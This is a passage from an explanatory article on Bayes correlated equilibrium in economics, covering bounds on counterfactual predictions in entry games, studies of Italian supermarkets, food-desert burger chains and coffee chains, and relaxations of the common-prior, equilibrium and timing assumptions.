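| +0.5 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.5 to 0.75 |

If nothing changes, holding information fixed gives an exact prediction of the worker's payoff, because the worker can always repeat their old choices and do equally well. It does not necessarily give an exact prediction of behaviour. If the firm's gain stayed at exactly 0.55, for example, the firm could keep investing or stop, and would earn zero on average either way.

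If the worker were always right, or right only half the time, the analyst could predict their payoff exactly after any change, because the worker would have to know everything or nothing. But to know how often workers are right, the analyst needs data on what the job would have been worth to people who turned it down. Suppose the analyst sees only that half of workers take the job and that it always suits them. The others may have known that the job would be bad for them, or may have thought it equally likely to be good or bad. If the job's value rose by 0.5, the average payoff could be anything from 0.75 to 1.

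Natural variation in payoffs can reveal much more. A firm invests if it thinks the chance of good demand is at least 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* is its gain in a good market. If *x* varied across markets for reasons unrelated to demand or to what firms knew, the share of firms investing at each *x* would show how often firms thought the chance was at least 1/(1 + *x*). With enough variation, the analyst could recover the whole distribution of beliefs without observing demand.

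### Two firms that might enter

With several players, the old behaviour also limits what they can know about each other. In the second example from Bergemann and colleagues, two firms each have an entry cost of 0 or 2, and all four combinations are equally likely. Before costs, a firm earns 3 if it enters alone and 1 if both enter. In the data, firms enter only when their cost is low.

Firms must therefore know their own costs. A high-cost firm must also know nothing about its rival's cost. It would gain 1 by entering alone and lose 1 by entering with its rival, so with no information about its rival's cost, it would expect to exactly break even by entering. With any information, it would sometimes think its rival was probably staying out, and would enter.

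For a change in the payoff from entry, the firms' combined average profit is:

| Change in the payoff from entry | Information fixed | Information free to change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 to 2 |
| None | 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 2.5 |
| +0.5 | 1.83 to 2.33 | 1 to 3 |
| +1.5 | 3 | 3 |

Even with no change in payoffs or information, profit could fall from 2 to 1.5, because the firms might switch to another equilibrium. They may have seen private cues about whose turn it was to enter and ignored them. If high-cost firms began to follow those cues, they would still break even, but they would take business from low-cost rivals. After an increase of 0.5, such cues can either raise or lower total profit, depending on how well they keep high-cost firms from entering together. (The cue that the article describes as best for profits would give 2.25, but one that tells high-cost firms to enter less often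 gives 2.33.)

### Removing shopping malls

Magnolfi and Roncoroni used their estimates for Italian supermarkets to predict what would happen if eight small markets lost their large malls. None of these markets had a large supermarket outside the mall. The simulations compare the model's predictions for markets of this kind with and without a mall. Magnolfi and Roncoroni ran them both allowing the chains' information to change and holding it fixed, though they think removing a mall would plausibly leave that information unchanged.

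The table, from the working paper, shows the change in the *highest possible* probability of each outcome, averaged over the eight markets:

| | BCE, information free to change | BCE, information fixed | All players know all shocks | Each player knows only its own shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No player enters | −0.24 to 0.27 | −0.22 to 0.29 | −0.56 to 0.04 | −0.29 |
| At least two players enter | −0.42 to 0.24 | −0.41 to 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.40 | 0.23 |
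| The cooperatives enter | −0.40 to 0.19 | −0.39 to 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.70 | 0.28 |

An analyst using either of the stricter assumptions would conclude that removing malls makes room for competing supermarkets. Without those assumptions, the effect could be positive or negative. *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures* also found that restrictive assumptions about information could produce qualitatively misleading predictions for grocery stores.

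Holding information fixed barely changes this table, but it has more effect on the predicted number of players. When information could change, removing the mall lowered the minimum predicted number in every market and raised the maximum in most. With fixed information, both the minimum and the maximum fell in most markets. Magnolfi and Roncoroni take this as a sign that malls may help supermarkets. The evidence is weak, because the actual number could rise even if both limits fall.

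At the best-fitting payoff values, fixing information narrowed the predicted ranges by about 20% on average and by over 60% in the best case, but considerable uncertainty remained. Using only those payoff values, instead of the whole confidence set, narrowed the ranges by just 30% when information was left free and 40% when it was fixed. So most of the width came from not knowing the players' information or which equilibrium they would play, and better payoff estimates would not remove it.

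### Supermarkets in food deserts

Koh asked what would happen to McDonald's and Burger King if 185 urban census tracts in Mississippi gained better access to supermarkets. The US government classifies these tracts as food deserts, meaning that incomes are low and many residents live more than half a mile from a large grocery store. The simulation assumes that McDonald's knows at least its own shock, and lets information and the choice of equilibrium change freely.

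| | Observed | Stable outcomes, after the change | BCE, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of the two chains present | 0.47 | 0.15 to 0.79 | 0.03 to 1.17 |
| McDonald's present | 30% | 4% to 23% | 0% to 67% |
| Burger King present | 17% | 0% to 72% | 0% to 100% |
| Neither present | 64% | 28% to 85% | 0% to 97% |

The only definite prediction is that the share of tracts with a McDonald's would fall by at least 7 percentage points. This requires the assumption that each chain is content with its decision after seeing its rival's. Under BCE alone, the share could also rise substantially. The prediction is also less certain than it looks, because with only 185 tracts the observed share of 30% has a standard error of more than 3 points. The stricter assumption that both chains know their own shocks gives no prediction, because no payoffs fitted the data under it.

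Koh also leaves out how grocery stores would respond to the burger chains and how a closure in one tract would affect the chains' decisions in neighbouring tracts.

### Cheaper entry for coffee chains

Hara and colleagues simulated a 40% cut in the cost to Starbucks and Dunkin' of entering a market, starting in 2003. They assumed that each chain knows at least its own shock, but otherwise let the chains' information change. Because they couldn't tell whether the chains help or hurt each other, they ran the simulation at both ends of the estimated range for that effect.

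For given payoffs, the highest and lowest predicted numbers of active chains were close together, so assuming exactly what each chain knew could have added little precision. Knowing more about a rival makes little difference to a chain whose profits hardly depend on that rival.

But the predictions differed widely between the two ends of the range, with more entry if the chains help each other. A rival changes yearly profit by at most about 0.13, and the cut in entry costs is worth more than 3, but the rival's effect recurs every year. At the study's discount factor of 0.9, the gap between the two ends of Dunkin's range, 0.23 a year, is worth about 2.3 if the rival stays indefinitely. The standard estimates, which assume that each chain knows only its own shock, lie between the two ends. An analyst who relied on them would miss most of the uncertainty about what the cut would do.

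## Which assumptions does the approach still make?

An analyst who uses BCE doesn't have to specify what the coffee chains or the supermarkets knew, but still assumes that players share a prior, draw correct conclusions from what they see, act at the same time and have payoffs of a known form. Economists have relaxed each of these assumptions, usually with weaker predictions as a result.

### Players who disagree about the odds

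Two traders can bet on a share price. If both agree to the bet, trader 2 pays trader 1 one unit if the price rises, and trader 1 pays trader 2 one unit if it falls. A trader who agrees also pays a fee of 0.1, even if the other declines. Suppose trader 1 puts the chance of a rise at 80% and trader 2 puts it at 20%, and each knows the other's estimate but thinks it is wrong. Each expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, so both agree.

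With a common prior, neither trader ever agrees in any BCE, whatever either of them has learned. Obedience requires that a trader who is told to agree wins enough on average to cover the fees that trader pays. One trader's winnings are the other's losses, so they cancel when we add the two traders' conditions together. That leaves the fees, so both conditions can hold only if no fees are paid.

In *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness*, Bergemann and Morris (2017) state this result for any trade that benefits exactly one side in each payoff state. The result also requires that the trade create no overall gain. If the winner gained 10 and the loser lost 1, two traders who thought a rise and a fall equally likely would each expect to gain, and would agree to trade.

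The common prior has long had critics. As *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) recounts, Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that two reasonable people could see the same evidence and still differ in their confidence. Morris himself argued in 1995 that it makes little sense to let people have individual beliefs and then require those beliefs to be equal.

Without a common prior, the limit of 1.72 investors in the two-firm game no longer holds either. Suppose each firm thinks its researchers write a glowing report only in good markets, when in fact they write one every time. Both firms then always invest, and each loses 0.125 on average.

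To find what remains possible when priors can differ, Bergemann and Morris use a procedure they call belief-free rationalizability:

1. Start with all of each player's actions.
2. Delete any action that is not a best response to any allowed belief. A belief can give any probabilities to the states and signals that the player thinks possible, but must give zero to those the player has ruled out.
3. Repeat the deletion, now also excluding beliefs in which other players take deleted actions, until no more actions can go.

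The surviving actions are provably exactly those that players could take in equilibrium given some extra signals, if players may disagree about what the signals mean. This result identifies which actions are possible but doesn't limit how often players take them.

Bergemann and Morris place this procedure in a table with three other concepts:

| | Extra signals may be informative about the state | Extra signals may only help players coordinate |
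|---|---|---|
| Priors may differ | Belief-free rationalizability | Interim correlated rationalizability |
| Common prior | BCE | Belief-invariant BCE |

The traders may bet under either concept in the top row and under neither in the bottom row. In the top row, they may bet even if both think a rise and a fall in the share price equally likely. If each expects the other to agree to the bet only when the other is going to lose, each expects a payoff of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The two firms can invest under both concepts in the left column and under neither in the right, because a firm that still thinks good and bad demand equally likely never invests.

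In some games the common prior does almost all the work. Suppose three firms choose outputs between 0 and 1. Each knows its own ideal output, and wants to produce 0.75 less than this for every unit by which it expects the other two, taken together, to exceed theirs. By Bergemann and Morris's results, this game has only one BCE, in which every firm produces its ideal output. We can check this directly:

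1. Write *xᵢ* for the amount by which firm *i* exceeds its ideal. Obedience requires *xᵢ* to equal −0.75 times the total that firm *i* expects for the other two.
2. Multiply both sides by *xᵢ* and average over all recommendations. The average of *xᵢ*² then equals −0.75 times the average of *xᵢ* × (the other two added together).
3. Add up the results for the three firms and rearrange:

   0.25 × E[*x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃²] + 0.75 × E[(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)²] = 0.

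   Neither term can be negative, so every *xᵢ* is zero.

(For a firm producing 0 or 1, the first equation may be an inequality, but the conclusion is the same.)

The third step works only because all three firms average with the same probabilities. If their priors can differ, every output between 0 and 1 survives the deletion procedure. A firm might exceed its ideal by 0.3 because it expects each of the others to fall short by 0.2. Those firms might fall short by 0.2 because each expects both of its rivals to exceed their ideals by about 0.13 each, and so on.

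An analyst could keep equilibrium and drop only the common prior, but this combination is hard to defend. Bergemann and Morris cite an argument by Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine that enough experience for players to learn to predict each other correctly would also teach them the true odds. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) gives a condition under which equilibria exist in a wide class of such games.

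### Players who can't predict each other

In equilibrium, players correctly understand how others act on the signals they receive. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer study how much this assumption contributes to estimates in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games* (2008). They replace it with levels of rationality. A player is rational at level 1 if their action is a best response to some belief about the others, at level 2 if they also believe that the others are rational at level 1, and so on. Rationalizability is the limit as the level increases.

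Suppose the two firms, whose shocks are equally likely to have any value from −1 to 1, each know only their own shock. A rival's presence lowers a firm's profit by 0.5. At level 1, we know only that a firm enters if its shock is above 0.5 and stays out if it is below 0. Its rival therefore enters between 25% and 50% of the time. A level 2 firm realises this, so it expects to lose between 0.125 and 0.25 from competition, and the lowest shock at which it enters must be in that range.

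The last column of the table shows what an analyst would infer about the cost of a rival's presence if each firm entered 40% of the time, as it does in equilibrium. Like Magnolfi and Roncoroni, the analyst considers costs up to 1.

| What the analyst assumes | Lowest shock at which a firm enters | Both firms enter | Inferred cost of a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 6.3% to 25% | 0.2 to 1 |
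| Level 2 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 14.1% to 19.1% | 0.4 to 1 |
| Level 3 | 0.19 to 0.22 | 15.3% to 16.5% | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| Equilibrium | 0.2 | 16% | 0.5 |

Assuming equilibrium adds little here to what a third level of rationality already implies. But each row from the second down also assumes that firms know the true distribution of each other's shocks and that the analyst knows exactly what each firm has seen. Magnolfi and Roncoroni keep equilibrium but drop the assumption about information, and their BCE range for the same data is 0.33 to 1.

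Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer show that when their entry game has several equilibria, the estimates remain wider than those based on equilibrium, however many levels of rationality the analyst assumes. In a first-price auction, rationalizability limits only how high bids can be, so the analyst can infer from a bid the least the item could be worth to the bidder, but not the most. If the analyst instead assumes that bidders with independent private values play an equilibrium, the whole distribution of values can be recovered.

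### Players who make mistakes

BCE also assumes that players do not consistently misinterpret evidence. Suppose the single firm, which gains 0.55 from investing in a good market and loses 1 in a bad one, believes its report is 80% accurate when it is only 60% accurate. If it invests whenever the report is good, it invests in 60% of good markets and 40% of bad ones. It then loses 0.035 on average, so this outcome is not a BCE.

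An analyst who didn't know the gain *x* could not detect the overconfidence from the data. Obedience to "invest" requires 0.3*x* − 0.2 ≥ 0, and obedience to "stay out" requires 0.2*x* − 0.3 ≤ 0, so the analyst would conclude that *x* is between 0.67 and 1.5. This range excludes the true value because the analyst would have mistaken overconfidence for a larger gain from investing.

Tests of what players know have the same weakness. Han and colleagues assume that airlines play a Bayes Nash equilibrium, so when their test rejects a hypothesis about an airline's information, the cause could be mistaken reasoning by the airlines.

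Laboratory experiments offer some evidence about how well people handle private recommendations. In Chicken, a player told to "dare" by Aumann's mediator benefits from obeying only if the other player is at least two-thirds likely to obey too. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) gave Chicken players private recommendations drawn from a publicly announced distribution. The recommendations changed the players' behaviour, which also differed from the Nash equilibrium in which players randomise independently.

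*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* describes an experiment with a similar game. The recommendations formed a correlated equilibrium with payoffs that no lottery over Nash equilibria could match, but people were reluctant to follow some of them. The same people did follow the recommendations when they played against robots that always obeyed, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Their reluctance therefore probably came from doubt about what the other player would do, rather than concern about that player's payoff.

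These experiments involve a real mediator, whereas an analyst who wants bounds needs to assume only that players respond correctly to whatever they have seen. But players can doubt what others will do even without a mediator, though experience may reduce these doubts. In Fujii's model, for example, players who keep their regret low end up inside the set of BCEs without understanding each other's reasoning at the start.

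### Which equilibrium will players choose?

An analyst's bounds hold whichever equilibrium the players choose, but a designer may need more, because the designer's outcome depends on which one they choose. *Information Design* credits Mathevet, Perego and Taneva (2020), in *On Information Design in Games*, with a formal version of the cautious designer's problem, in which the designer chooses the information and the players then settle on the equilibrium worst for the designer.

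Suppose an official wants as much investment as possible from the two firms that gain an extra 0.1 by investing together. The public announcement that can produce 1.72 investors on average also has an equilibrium in which nobody invests. To exclude that equilibrium, a public announcement must make investing worthwhile even for a firm that expects the other not to invest. Both firms can then invest in at most 55% of bad markets, for an average of 1.55 investors.

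The official can guarantee more than this with private reports:

- Firm 1's report is favourable in every good market and just under 55% of bad ones. Firm 1 gains by following it even if firm 2 never invests.
- Firm 2's report is favourable whenever firm 1's is, and also in just under 15.5% of bad markets where firm 1's is not. Firm 2 would lose by following this report if it expected to be alone. But it can work out that firm 1 will follow its own report, and the extra payoff from investing together makes up the difference.

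Neither firm invests after an unfavourable report, because such a report proves that demand is bad. The game has only one equilibrium, with about 1.63 investors on average. A longer chain of messages, in which neither firm knows which of them has to invest without relying on the other, raises that average very slightly. Private reports are therefore better than public ones for an official who fears the worst equilibrium, but the two are equally good for an official who can count on the best equilibrium.

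Mathevet and colleagues apply their method to an investment game too. They describe a designer's options in terms of the beliefs that information can create, including players' beliefs about each other's beliefs, rather than in terms of recommendations. Their solution extends the concavification method, which Kamenica and Gentzkow used for one player, to many players. It works under various assumptions about which equilibrium the players choose.

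The distinction matters most where a bad equilibrium would be disastrous. *Adversarial coordination and information design* (2025) points out that policymakers worried about bank runs don't usually trust the market to behave as they would like. Under the best policy in its model, everyone can predict what the others will do, but not why. A depositor who leaves their money in the bank can't tell whether the others are doing so because the bank is certain to survive or only because they expect one another to.

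### Players who move in turn

The obedience conditions also assume that nobody can respond to what others do. Suppose firm 1 chooses the size of its plant and firm 2 decides whether to enter the market:

| | Firm 2 enters | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 builds a large plant** | 1, −1 | 4, 0 |
| **Firm 1 builds a small plant** | 2, 1 | 5, 0 |

(Firm 1's payoff comes first.) If the firms choose simultaneously, the small plant is always better for firm 1, so in the only BCE firm 1 builds a small plant and firm 2 enters. But if firm 2 sees the plant before deciding, a large plant keeps it out, and firm 1 earns 4 instead of 2. An analyst who assumed simultaneous choices and saw only large plants would conclude that large plants were cheaper to run than they are.

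The stage-by-stage mediator of Makris and Renou solves this problem when the analyst knows the order of moves, because it can tell firm 2 to enter only if firm 1 has built a small plant. Laura Doval and Jeffrey Ely study the harder case where the analyst knows neither the players' information nor the order of moves. The possible outcomes then include both a small plant with entry and a large plant without it.

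As Bergemann and Morris note in their 2019 survey, information can also be used to reward behaviour when players act more than once. Suppose the single firm can run a pilot project this year at a loss of 0.1, and must decide next year whether to invest. Without information it wouldn't invest, but if it knew demand exactly, it would earn 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 on average. A consultant who promised to reveal demand only after a pilot could therefore persuade the firm to run one. An analyst who considered only this year's payoffs would call the pilot irrational.

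### Payoffs and probabilities

BCE takes the payoffs and the odds of each payoff state as given. In theoretical work the analyst simply assumes them, while empirical researchers estimate some of them and assume the rest:

| Application | What the analyst estimates | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of price discrimination | Nothing | How many consumers have each value |
| Lowest revenue from a first-price auction | Nothing | The distribution of bidders' values |
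| Offshore oil leases | The mean and spread of lease values | A common value for all bidders, with a normal distribution between two cutoffs |
| English voters | The effect of distance from a party | A standard normal distribution of tastes |
| Supermarkets and burger chains | The effects of rivals and local conditions, and the correlation between shocks | The form of the profit function and of the shocks' distribution |
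| Coffee chains | Entry costs and the effects of rivals and local conditions | How much chains value future profits, and that shocks are new each year |

An error in the assumed odds can make sensible behaviour look impossible. If good and bad demand are equally likely, the single firm invests at most 77.5% of the time. If the probability of good demand is actually 60%, the limit is 93%. An analyst who assumed even odds and saw the firm invest in 90% of markets would wrongly conclude that it was irrational or that its gain was larger than 0.55.

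Analysts have to assume something, as Gualdani and Sinha found when they put no restriction on voters' tastes. Tekdir dropped the assumption of known demand when analysing price discrimination and still found useful limits, but consumers in that model face a much simpler choice, because each just compares the price with their own value.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Even with all these assumptions, the bounds may be too wide to answer the original research question, such as whether malls harm supermarkets or, in the model of Bergemann and Morris, whether firms want to match or offset each other's investment. A range that includes both large gains and large losses is little help to a planning authority deciding whether to approve a mall.

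A defender of BCE can reply that a narrower estimate is better only if the assumption behind it is true. In the first entry example, the same records gave a single cost of competition under Nash equilibrium and a sixteenfold range under obedience. All the extra precision came from assuming that the firms had no private cues about each other's plans, and nothing in the records supported that assumption. Pearce, one of the economists who introduced rationalizability, defended its many possible outcomes in a similar way, calling this indeterminacy "an accurate reflection of the difficult situation faced by players" (quoted in Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer).

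Weak assumptions about information are only one reason a BCE range can be wide. Small samples, features that vary too little between markets, and not knowing which equilibrium the players chose also widen it. To measure what an information assumption contributes, we can compare the ranges with and without it. For the effect of the Italian cooperatives on their rivals, the 95% range was 4.19 wide when Magnolfi and Roncoroni assumed only that players knew their own shocks. It was still 1.67 wide, or 40% as wide, when they assumed that all players knew everything.

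BCE also allows for information that no real firm could have, such as signals that depend on a rival's private costs in the most misleading way. An analyst who can rule this out, or who knows that the players had more information than the minimum, discards that knowledge by reporting the widest range. It is more useful to repeat the calculation under several assumptions and see which conclusions change, as Magnolfi and Roncoroni did.
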